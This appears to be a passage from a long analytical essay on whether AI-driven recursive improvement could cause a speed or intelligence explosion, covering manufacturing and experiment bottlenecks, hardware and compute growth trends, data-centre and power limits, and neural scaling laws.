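With any fixed delay in the cycle, however short, growth no longer becomes infinite in a finite time and eventually becomes exponential. If the only fixed delay is three months in the factory, hardware still improves very quickly. If 21 of the 24 months are fixed, AI designers complete no more doublings in ten years than people would. The outcome depends mostly on how much of the cycle is spent thinking, and none of Solomonoff, Yudkowsky and Chalmers estimated that.

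Supporters of the loop can answer that designers would also use their extra time to improve the factories, replace trial production with simulation, and invent faster manufacturing methods. Thorstad accepts that some of these processes could speed up, but not that all of them would become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Mining, energy supply, specialised machinery and construction would each have to improve, and a persistent delay in any one would hold up the rest.

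Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a broader objection in his essay *Thinkism* (2008), named after the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem by thought alone. Scientists also need experiments, which can't go faster than the cells, materials or machines being studied. A very fast AI could read everything ever published about ageing and still lack the data for a cure, because nobody had collected them. The objection doesn't rule out acceleration, since a fast AI could choose better experiments and run more of them at once. But like the factory delay, the need for experiments limits acceleration, and much more severely in medicine than in chip design.

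Kitchen thought the loop was already operating. Chip designers used computers for simulation, circuit layout and checking, so each generation of machines helped them produce the next. But the doubling time had stayed roughly constant. He thought intelligent machines might shorten it, but he did not expect it to shrink towards zero.

That history is only a weak test of the speed explosion, because the designers' own thinking never got faster. *Why AI may not foom* describes a programmer who spends 5 percent of the working day looking through code. Even a perfect tool for this task would make the programmer only about 5 percent faster. Human thought has been the largest part of chip design that hasn't sped up, and the speed explosion starts when machines take over that part too.

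### What people inside and outside would see

Once machines match human designers, extra speed is enough to produce the next machine sooner, even if it doesn't make them more intelligent. Hanson's first objection to Yudkowsky was that computer power "does not equal smartness", and Kitchen replied that it didn't have to. Vinge pointed out that a sped-up dog would still lack human insight. That doesn't undermine the argument, because the machines that start the loop can already do the design work.

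Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist who devised AIXI, asked in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) what would actually explode in an intelligence explosion. He imagined a virtual world of software minds and considered different ways of using extra computing power.

| Use of the extra computing power | What the inhabitants experience | What people outside see |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up the minds and their surroundings equally | No change, except that the outside world seems slower | The same behaviour, faster and faster |
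| Speed up only the minds | More time to think about each event | Better-considered decisions |
| Speed up only the surroundings | More information for each decision, but less thought about it | Better-informed decisions |
| Add more minds | No change in individual ability | More inventions per year |

In the first case, the inhabitants would not notice their intelligence exploding. If their speed rose hyperbolically, they would experience an endless future within a finite time for us, and the outside world would seem to them to slow to a halt. Outsiders could record events and replay them in slow motion, but would fall ever further behind. Eventually they might see only noise, because perfectly compressed information looks random to anyone who can't decode it. Hutter concluded that computing speed could explode without anyone observing an explosion of intelligence.

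AI chip designers would be in the second case, because their thinking would speed up but factories and laboratories would not. At a thousand times human speed, three months in the factory would feel like 250 years. The designers could think very carefully about each test result, and Hutter expected this to improve their decisions. But he also suspected that there was a limit to what anyone could do with so little information, which is Kelly's objection from the designers' point of view.

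Hutter also warned that an infinity can come from the choice of scale. Suppose a chess program's skill, I, rises steadily towards perfect play at I = 1. Measured as 1/(1 − I), its skill appears to grow to infinity, although each real improvement is small. Measuring design work in hours avoids this problem, so a speed explosion is easier to define than an intelligence explosion.

### Whether fast growth can last

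Thorstad mainly argues against Good's intelligence explosion. In a 2022 working paper he called the growth assumptions behind it implausible, but in the 2024 published version he calls them only "undersupported", which is easier to defend.

He objects most strongly to the assumption that very fast growth would continue. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, at times faster than exponentially. A well-known model from 1960 fit the past data well and predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026. That growth did not last, and by 2019 the United Nations was projecting that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

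Chalmers combined the speed explosion with a second loop of growing intelligence, so he needed that growth to last. If each generation of machines were 10 percent more intelligent as well as twice as fast, both speed and intelligence would pass any finite level within four years. He argued that small differences in ability can have large effects on design, citing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that one example from the start of a field, when the easy discoveries are still available, is weak evidence about the hundredth round of self-improvement. He adds that many people at the time may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer.

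In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gave the argument a more general form:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Recalcitrance is the quality-adjusted design effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. Suppose an AI's design effort is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, growth is hyperbolic, which is faster than exponential. Bostrom supported the assumption of falling recalcitrance by supposing that roughly constant effort had been doubling the capacity of AI systems every 18 months.

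Thorstad disputes this on two grounds. One is that research effort increased eighteen-fold, which he takes as evidence that recalcitrance was rising. That doesn't follow for hardware, because Bostrom defined recalcitrance per unit of improvement, not per doubling. By 2014 a doubling took eighteen times as much effort as in 1971, but it added about three million times as many transistors to a chip, so the effort for each extra transistor had fallen more than 100,000-fold.

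Thorstad's other argument is stronger. Chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, an increase of about 33 million times, and he finds it implausible that computers became that much more intelligent. If intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware, hyperbolic growth in intelligence would require even faster growth in hardware. This counts against Bostrom's argument and the second half of Chalmers's. It matters less for a pure speed explosion, because a human-level designer running 33 million times as fast does 33 million times as much thinking, whether or not we call it more intelligent.

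In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson responded to recent critics with philosophical and empirical arguments for taking the singularity hypothesis more seriously. Davidson had already worked on a version of the loop that avoids the delays of chip manufacturing.

### A loop that needs no new chips

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, argues that an intelligence explosion could happen on a fixed amount of computing power. They count a model's structure, training method and data as software, along with the programs people build around it. If researchers halve the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, all of which can look for the next improvement. Hutter thought such an explosion was implausible, even with better algorithms, but he offered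 no calculation.

This loop accelerates if the number of researchers grows faster than discoveries get harder. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The first doubling in the table takes six months, which Eth and Davidson estimate is roughly the recent pace.

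| r | Months for successive doublings | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48 | slows down |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | exponential |
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | unlimited within about 20 months |

Eth and Davidson compared past gains in software efficiency with growth in the number of human researchers. They found that efficiency had probably grown faster, which would put r above 1. If so, the first AI systems able to do all AI research could produce far better ones within months, using the same chips.

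*Why AI may not foom* suggests a slower start, because an AI that only equals the world's AI researchers would make progress only as fast as they do. The post imagines AI reaching this level in 2080, after eighty years of research. If each further year adds one more year's worth of progress, software would take more than fifty years to double in quality. That estimate assumes linear progress, which the recent record contradicts. Eth and Davidson also expect AI to remain roughly equal to human researchers only briefly, because soon after AI could do all the research, companies could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones.

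A more serious problem is that as the number of researchers grew, companies also gave them more computing power for experiments. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used for the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the past decade. If larger experiments produced part of the progress, Eth and Davidson attribute too much of it to researchers, and r is too high for a loop in which computing power stays fixed.

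In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data from four AI companies to test whether research labour can replace experimental compute or whether each needs the other. They got opposite answers from two models. In the simpler one, labour could replace compute. In the other, which allows for experiments growing along with the largest AI models, the two were complements, so adding researchers without adding compute would soon help little. Data from only four companies can't settle which model is right.

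Eth and Davidson respond to the shortage by arguing that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This works if small experiments reliably show what will help a large model. If some effects appear only at the largest scale, researchers have to test ideas on the largest models, and those experiments will need less computing power only if companies stop making their models larger.

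Training takes time too, often months for each new model. Eth and Davidson suggest using efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If efficiency doubled, developers could train the same model in half the time or a larger model in the same time, but they couldn't get the full benefit of both. They would have to give up some capability in each generation to keep the loop fast.

### Signs of the loop so far

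AI researchers are divided on whether such a loop would be powerful. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed them on how likely it was that, if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent chose 41 to 60 percent, the same range as in 2016. AI systems had improved greatly in between, so the answers may reflect people's general attitude to the argument more than anything they had observed.

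Genewein and colleagues write that the automation of AI research has only just begun. They expect frictions to eventually turn any hyperbolic growth into an S-shaped curve, but do not know when. AI already contributes to both versions of the loop. One system they cite found faster methods of matrix multiplication, the main calculation in neural networks, and also improved circuits in production chips. Another project translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. These results show that AI can do useful parts of the work, but they do not show that each improvement brings the next one sooner.

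The pace of research inside an AI company is a more direct measure. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress attributable to AI. This is evidence against a powerful loop already running there, but not against a smaller speed-up. Amdahl's law also makes a doubling hard to reach while people still do much of the work. Even if AI did half of the research instantly, the other half would take as long as before, so the overall pace would only double. The kind of loop Eth and Davidson describe would begin only after AI had taken over nearly all of the remaining half.

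## How fast hardware improves, and how much of compute growth it explains

Each of the four views assumes something about how fast hardware improves. Transistor counts give the longest record. Thorstad cites a 33-million-fold rise between 1972 and 2022, which is 25 doublings in 50 years, or one every two years, as Moore forecast in 1975. This slightly overstates the pace, because the 2022 chip, Apple's M1 Ultra, consists of two separate pieces of silicon. Counting only one gives 24 doublings, or one every 25 months.

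More transistors don't automatically make a computer faster. Transistor counts and speed rose together for about thirty years, but they stopped rising together in the mid-2000s.

### Why clock speeds levelled off

A processor works in time with a clock. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, ran at 740,000 ticks a second. By late 2004, the company's Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 billion ticks a second (3.8 GHz), about 5,000 times as fast, so the clock rate had doubled every 2.7 years on average. The fastest desktop processors of 2024 reached 6.2 GHz in short bursts, only 1.6 times the Pentium 4's rate. If the earlier trend had continued, they would have run at more than 600 GHz.

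The earlier trend depended on a relationship that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly

P = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to raise its voltage by one volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock rate. If engineers shrink every dimension by a factor k and lower the voltage by the same factor, C and V both fall by k, and the clock can run k times as fast. Power per transistor then falls by k². Since k² times as many transistors fit on the same area, the chip produces no more heat than before. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, and while it lasted each generation of chips was both denser and faster at no cost in power.

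Dennard scaling ended when voltage could fall no further, because at low voltages transistors don't switch off completely and current leaks through them. With voltage fixed, a smaller transistor running at a faster clock rate uses as much power as the larger one it replaces, so doubling the number of transistors on a chip doubles its heat. Holding the clock rate steady limits the increase to about 40 percent per doubling. Designers mostly did this, and used the extra transistors to put more processors on each chip.

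Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally built to draw images, took this approach furthest. Nvidia's V100 and H100, two of the main AI chips of the past decade, run at 1.5 to 2 GHz, about half the clock rate of the 2004 Pentium. But an H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, or roughly half a million operations per clock cycle. It does about eight times as much arithmetic per second as a V100, almost entirely because it performs more operations at once.

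Throughput therefore kept growing while serial speed nearly stopped improving. Before 2005, a programmer who waited two years got a faster program without changing it. Since then, only programs that can be split into many parts running at the same time have gained much speed. Neural networks can be split this way because they consist mostly of matrix multiplications, in which thousands of products can be calculated independently. A program that reasons in one long chain of steps would have gained very little. The second link in Moravec's argument, that AI systems benefit from hardware improvements, has held for methods that suit parallel chips.

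Whether chips improve in speed or only in throughput also matters for the speed explosion. Chips that improve only in throughput would allow more AI designers in each generation, as in Solomonoff's model, but they would not make each designer think faster, which Yudkowsky's model requires. How much faster a single AI system can be made to run is partly a separate question from either trend.

### The rates people measure

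Estimates of how fast price-performance improves differ. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, puts the improvement for AI training hardware at about 1.3 times a year, while Genewein and colleagues use 1.5, a rate they say has held for six decades. Over ten years, the first rate gives a 14-fold improvement and the second a 58-fold one.

Whole machines have improved much faster. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues collected data on 500 systems for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they began operating. Performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year from 2019 to early 2025, compared with 1.45 a year for the fastest conventional supercomputer between 1994 and 2023. Pilz and colleagues attribute the difference to AI chips that specialise in the arithmetic neural networks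 need, and to companies raising their budgets much faster than the governments that paid for most earlier supercomputers.

Training compute has grown faster still. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four to six. Part of this growth comes from longer training. The largest runs lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year, according to figures Pilz and colleagues cite. The largest company-owned machines also tripled in performance each year, measured in whichever number format they ran fastest. Multiplied together, these rates imply that training compute grew 4.2-fold a year, which matches another estimate for training runs between 2018 and 2024.

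| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance (Barnett) | 1.3 times | 2.6 years |
| Price-performance (Genewein and colleagues) | 1.5 times | 1.7 years |
| Leading AI supercomputers (Pilz and colleagues) | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Largest training runs | 4 to 5 times | 5 to 6 months |

The claims that AI hardware doubles every six months and that it doubles every two and a half years may both be right, because they may refer to different quantities. Only price-performance measures how much computing performance a dollar buys.

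### Splitting growth between chips and budgets

Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the past decade. Combined with their figure for price-performance, this gives

1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75 times a year

which is close to the fourfold growth they report for the largest training runs. Because the two factors multiply, the fair way to share out the growth is by logarithms, which amounts to counting doublings. A factor of 1.5 is 0.58 doublings and a factor of 2.5 is 1.32, for a total of 1.91 doublings a year. Better hardware therefore supplied 31 percent of the growth and higher spending 69 percent.

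The supercomputer data give almost the same split. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of leading machines rose by a factor of 1.9 a year, after inflation, while performance rose by a factor of 2.5. Performance per dollar therefore improved by a factor of about 1.3 a year, which accounts for 30 percent of the growth in performance.

In the same data, the number of chips in a leading machine and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, so higher performance per chip accounts for half of the growth. But some of that improvement came from making each chip bigger, hotter and more expensive. The cost of a machine rose by a factor of 1.9 a year while its chip count rose by 1.6, so the hardware cost per chip rose by about 19 percent a year. Power per chip, calculated the same way, rose by about 25 percent a year.

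The same problem affects claims about individual products. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2018 that its GPUs had become 25 times faster in five years, or 1.9 times a year. He pointed to AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network, which had taken six days to train on two graphics cards and now took 18 minutes on Nvidia's DGX-2 server, 480 times as fast. But the two cards had cost about $1,000 and the server cost $399,000, so most of the speed-up came from using a much more expensive machine. This price comparison understates Nvidia's progress, since the server's price includes many parts that the two cards also needed, but it shows why speed per machine is a poor measure of hardware progress.

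Some of the measured improvement also comes from less precise arithmetic. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. During the period Pilz and colleagues studied, developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers and partly to 8-bit ones. Each step is a real gain if the model trains equally well, but developers can halve the number of bits only a few more times.

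The cost data are rough. Pilz and colleagues estimated most costs from chip counts and list prices, and expect to be within a factor of three of the true figure in 90 percent of cases. Their dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Comparing just the first and last record holders gives a much lower rate of improvement. xAI's Colossus had 57 times the performance of Summit, an American government machine that opened in 2018 and still led in 2019, at 35 times the cost. That would be only a 1.6-fold improvement in performance per dollar over nearly seven years. But governments often get large discounts, so this comparison may understate the improvement.

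Even allowing generously for these errors, recent AI progress has tracked budgets more closely than chip improvement. During Moravec's big freeze, by contrast, shrinking budgets cancelled the gains from cheaper hardware. The recent pattern supports Moravec's claim if "hardware" means the machines researchers can get, but not if it means the rate at which chips improve.

The split is an accounting exercise, so it doesn't show what would have happened if chips had not improved. Cheaper computing makes AI products better and more profitable, which attracts investment. Pilz and colleagues describe a similar cycle in which investment pays for better machines, the machines produce more capable systems, and those systems attract users and more investment. Without better chips, companies might not have raised their budgets so quickly.

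Counting FLOP may also understate what chips contribute to running models. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to late 2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The first figure accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. This is only one year's result, but it suggests chip designers are improving things that a FLOP count leaves out.

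### What the 2024 assessment expected

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, from 2024, is the most detailed attempt to find where growth would stop. It examines whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year, which would take them to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, some 10,000 times as much as GPT-4 probably used. It estimates the largest run that each possible obstacle would allow.

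| Possible limit by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electric power at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Electric power across many American sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays within the training run | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI's "Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" predicts that power will run short first. It compares a 2030 training run with that of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 16,000 H100s and needed 27 megawatts (MW). If growth stays on trend, the 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. The paper assumes that chips will be four times as energy-efficient by then, that 8-bit arithmetic will double efficiency again, and that training runs will last three times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, but the run would still need about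 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts (GW). Few power stations produce that much. Companies could spread the work over several sites, as they reportedly have for some models, but the sites would need very fast connections between them.

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. In 2024 Epoch AI identified this memory, and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor, as the main limits on chip production. Cutting back on memory would leave processing capacity unused. An H100 can read about 3.4 trillion bytes a second, so it sits idle part of the time unless it performs about 300 operations on each byte. Genewein and colleagues warn that as models grow, moving data can take longer than calculating with it, and adding processors then helps less and less.

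### Delays that more chips can't remove

The last row of the table is again about serial speed. During training, a model processes examples in batches. The system adjusts the model's numbers after each batch, and the next batch uses the adjusted model, so the batches have to run one after another. Within each batch, the calculation also has to pass through the model's layers in order, forwards and then backwards, with chips exchanging results along the way.

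Larger batches keep more chips busy, but beyond the critical batch size, extra examples add little to what the model learns from each batch. A much larger run therefore needs more batches in sequence. If each batch takes at least one second, a 100-day run can process at most 8.64 million batches, however many chips the developer buys. In 1967, Amdahl made the same argument about a single computer.

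Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how large a training run could get before moving data slowed it down. They modelled a simplified neural network and four ways of dividing its training among chips: by training examples, slices of a layer, groups of layers, or specialised subnetworks. With H100s and the training methods of 2024, chips would spend more of their time waiting for data once a run passed about 10^28 FLOP. Above 10^31 FLOP, the delays would make the run infeasible.

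These are theoretical results, and no known training run has come close enough to test them. The largest run that Epoch AI lists trained Grok 4, an xAI model from July 2025, and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If training runs grow four- or fivefold a year from there, they would reach the first threshold around the middle of 2027 and the second in 2031 or 2032. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think new hardware and better ways of dividing the work could raise both thresholds.

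Distance sets a minimum for some of these delays. Light in a glass fibre takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres, and a modern chip runs through millions of cycles in that time. Developers who spread a training run across the country therefore need methods that exchange results less often.

### The position in late 2026

Data centres have grown faster than forecast. Pilz and colleagues projected how large the leading machine would be in June 2026 if past trends continued. In March 2026 the largest site was one in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for Anthropic. The table compares the projection with Epoch AI's estimates for that site. Computing power is in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide it.

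| | Projected for June 2026 | New Carlisle, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | 500,000 | about 700,000 |
| Power | 600 MW | 1,100 MW |
| Cost | $14 billion, hardware only | $35 billion, total capital cost |

The site had 1.4 times the projected computing power but needed 1.8 times the projected electricity. The costs aren't directly comparable because the projection leaves out the buildings, which Pilz and colleagues estimate at about $10 billion per gigawatt. Subtracting them from the site's cost leaves around $24 billion, or 1.7 times the projection. The two sources may also convert chips into H100-equivalents differently. On these figures, companies got ahead of the trend by spending more, and there is no sign that the hardware improved faster than expected.

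Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for electric power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Computing power therefore grew 3.3 times a year and electric power 2.3 times, so computing power per watt at the record sites improved by about 1.4 times a year. The 2024 assessment had expected single sites of 1 to 5 GW by 2030. New Carlisle passed 1 GW four years early, and if growth continued at the same pace, a site would reach 5 GW 22 months later, at the start of 2028.

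Growth would be somewhat slower under the plans announced so far. Colossus 2, now the largest site, was due to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and the largest site planned for January 2028 would have 3.7 million. The largest site's computing power would then double about every ten months, compared with every seven until now. Companies may still announce larger sites.

Chip supply is also roughly at the level required for the 2024 assessment's projection. By January 2026, the world's AI chips totaled more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. They required more than 10 GW of power, the technology news site The Decoder reported in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with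 about sixfold in 2023. If the total grows at the same 2.5-fold rate, it will approach 600 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2030. In 2024 the researchers assumed that one developer could gather 10 to 40 percent of the available supply, which would now mean 60 to 230 million. Their central estimate was 100 million.

It is harder to tell whether training runs have kept up. At four times a year from Grok 4, they would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in late 2029, just in time. But Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in 2026, when a run on trend would already have been about three times as large. Companies now seldom publish these figures, so they may have trained larger models without saying so. They certainly had the machines. The compute available for a run is

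number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

A million H100s working at 40 percent of their peak speed for 100 days would perform about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP, seven times the estimate for training Grok 4. Companies also need those machines for experiments and for running finished models, which, according to Epoch AI, each account for about as much of AI's power demand as training does.

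Supply has become tight despite this growth. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for running models was growing much faster than the capacity to run them, and in November demand for chips still exceeded supply, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The leading developers have also been growing faster than the industry that supplies them. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. If they started from a quarter and grew fourfold a year while the world total grew 2.5 times, they would use all of it within three years. Their growth would have to slow to about the pace of chip production well before then.

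### How far away the physical limits are

Even with unlimited money, computing has a minimum energy cost. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least

E = k × T × ln 2

of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. Genewein and colleagues cite work that uses this principle to derive lower bounds on the energy cost of intelligence.

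An H100 uses 700 watts to perform about 10^15 operations a second, or 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation. If each operation erased only the 16 bits of a single result, the physical minimum energy would be about 15 million times lower. Pilz and colleagues found that the energy efficiency of leading AI machines improves by a factor of 1.34 a year, and at that rate it would take 56 years to reach the minimum. A real circuit also erases many intermediate results. If it erased 10,000 bits per operation, the minimum would be 24,000 times lower than the H100's energy use, and reaching it would take about 34 years.

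Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, won't stop growth before 2030. Chip designers will run into problems with leakage, heat and transistor width much sooner. Circuits that avoid erasing information could in principle use less energy than this limit, but nobody builds AI chips that way.

### If spending stops rising

Spending has grown faster than the other factors, but it can't keep doing so for long. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, or about $40 billion at an annual rate. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold. Five more years of fourfold growth would bring Anthropic's spending to $41 trillion a year, more than the output of the American economy.

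The trend could still last for the rest of the decade. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading machine of June 2030 would have $200 billion of hardware and about $90 billion of buildings. Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, so a project of that size is conceivable if AI earns enough to pay for it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also concludes that growth can probably continue until then. According to that report, a slowdown would most likely come from a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, or a shortage of chips or energy.

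The next table separates the two factors, using the rates from Genewein and colleagues and, in the last row, the lower estimate of price-performance.

| | Growth in compute per year | Years to grow 10-fold | Years to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trends continue | 3.75 times | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| Chips stop improving, spending keeps rising | 2.5 times | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Spending stops rising, chips improve 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 5.7 | 17 |
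| Spending stops rising, chips improve 1.3 times | 1.3 times | 8.8 | 26 |

A halt in chip progress would slow compute growth much less than a halt in spending growth, as long as investors kept paying. If budgets levelled off, compute would double every 20 to 32 months instead of about every six. Developers could offset some of this by training for longer, but only for a while. Epoch AI thinks runs longer than a year are unlikely, because a developer would rather start again with better methods than finish a run with outdated ones.

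If spending on chips stopped growing, growth in the total stock of computing power would slow more gradually than growth in purchases, because companies keep their older chips. If the computing power bought each year had been growing 3.75-fold annually, and spending then stayed flat with no chips retired, the stock would grow 2.1-fold in the first year, 1.8-fold in the second and 1.7-fold in the third, before settling towards 1.5-fold a year. A developer renting chips on a fixed budget would be affected immediately, because each year's training run could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as the last.

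## What scaling laws and benchmark records show

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To measure how much a larger training run improves the model, researchers can test its predictions on text it wasn't trained on. The model's error, called its loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

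### Two formulas for prediction error

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and the datasets held 22 million to 23 billion tokens. With the best model size for each budget, the loss followed a power law across eight orders of magnitude of compute:

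L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, C is training compute and C₀ is a fitted constant.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted a different formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E, estimated at 1.69, is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The other fitted values are A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Better models can reduce only the loss above E, called the reducible loss. Training compute, C, is about 6ND FLOP. If a developer divides this compute well between a larger model and more data, the reducible loss is proportional to C raised to the power −αβ/(α + β), or about −0.155.

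*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and refitted the formula. The refitted exponents combine to 0.178.

| Fit | Exponent for compute | Fall in reducible loss from ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.050 | 11% | 1 million times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.155 | 30% | about 90 times |
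| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.178 | 34% | about 50 times |

The first row looks far worse mainly because Kaplan's formula has no floor, so it treats the whole loss as reducible. In Hoffmann's formula, about a third of the loss is reducible at 10^20 FLOP, which is within the range Kaplan studied. Ten times the compute then cuts the total loss by 10 percent, almost the same as Kaplan's 11. The formulas diverge at larger scales, and at 6 × 10^23 FLOP the same tenfold increase cuts the total loss by only about 3.5 percent in Hoffmann's. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their trend had to flatten before the loss reached zero, but saw no sign of this in their data.

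Under either formula, prediction improves slowly even when hardware grows exponentially. With Hoffmann's exponent, doubling compute removes about a tenth of the remaining reducible loss.

### Why the two fits disagreed about model size

The fits also led to different recommendations for using more compute. For ten times the compute, Kaplan's results implied a model 5.4 times as large trained on 1.9 times as much data, while Hoffmann's implied increasing both about 3.2 times. Developers had followed Kaplan and trained most of the largest models before 2022 on only about 300 billion tokens.

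Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule, which sets how much the model changes at each step of training. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) tested this by reproducing Kaplan's procedure and correcting it one step at a time. The table gives the exponent a in N ∝ C^a, which describes how fast the best model size N grows with compute C.

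| Procedure | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's procedure reproduced | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up at the start of training | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and other settings for each model size, without decay | 0.50 |

The schedule made little difference. Kaplan's warm-up was too long for small models, which needed extra data to get through it. Kaplan's team also didn't count the last layer's computation, which was most of the total in the smallest models. Kaplan's exponent was 0.88, or 0.73 after a correction for batch size. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) reached a similar conclusion by simulation. It started from Hoffmann's formula, left out the parameters that store the vocabulary, used only small models, and got an exponent close to 0.73.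 The disagreement therefore came mostly from how Kaplan's team counted and trained small models.

### Predicting beyond the data

Hoffmann's team tested their result on a much larger run. Their experiments at fixed compute budgets used up to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. DeepMind had trained a model called Gopher with almost 200 times that much compute, and the team's fits implied that a model a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on four times the data, would have been better. The team trained this smaller model, named it Chinchilla, and found that it beat Gopher on a large range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent, more than 7 points higher than Gopher.

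This was a success for extrapolation, although it tested how to divide a compute budget more than the exact loss. The fitted constants were less reliable. Besiroglu and colleagues showed that Hoffmann's published formula implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla used 20. The fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had biased the predictions further. The refitted formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter.

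Predictions also depend on which runs the formulas are fitted to. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that their curve bent slightly, so fitting only small models would have led to different predictions from fitting large ones. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted Hoffmann's and Kaplan's formulas to runs that all had the same ratio of tokens to parameters, then predicted runs with other ratios. On average, Hoffmann's formula explained 78 percent of the variation and Kaplan's 50 percent.

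Grok 4's training run, the largest on Epoch AI's list, used about 170,000 times as much compute as Hoffmann's largest fixed-budget experiments. Theory gives little reason to trust extrapolation that far, because it remains unclear why the loss follows a power law at all, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025). Genewein and colleagues call scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range but cite cases in which simple ones break down.

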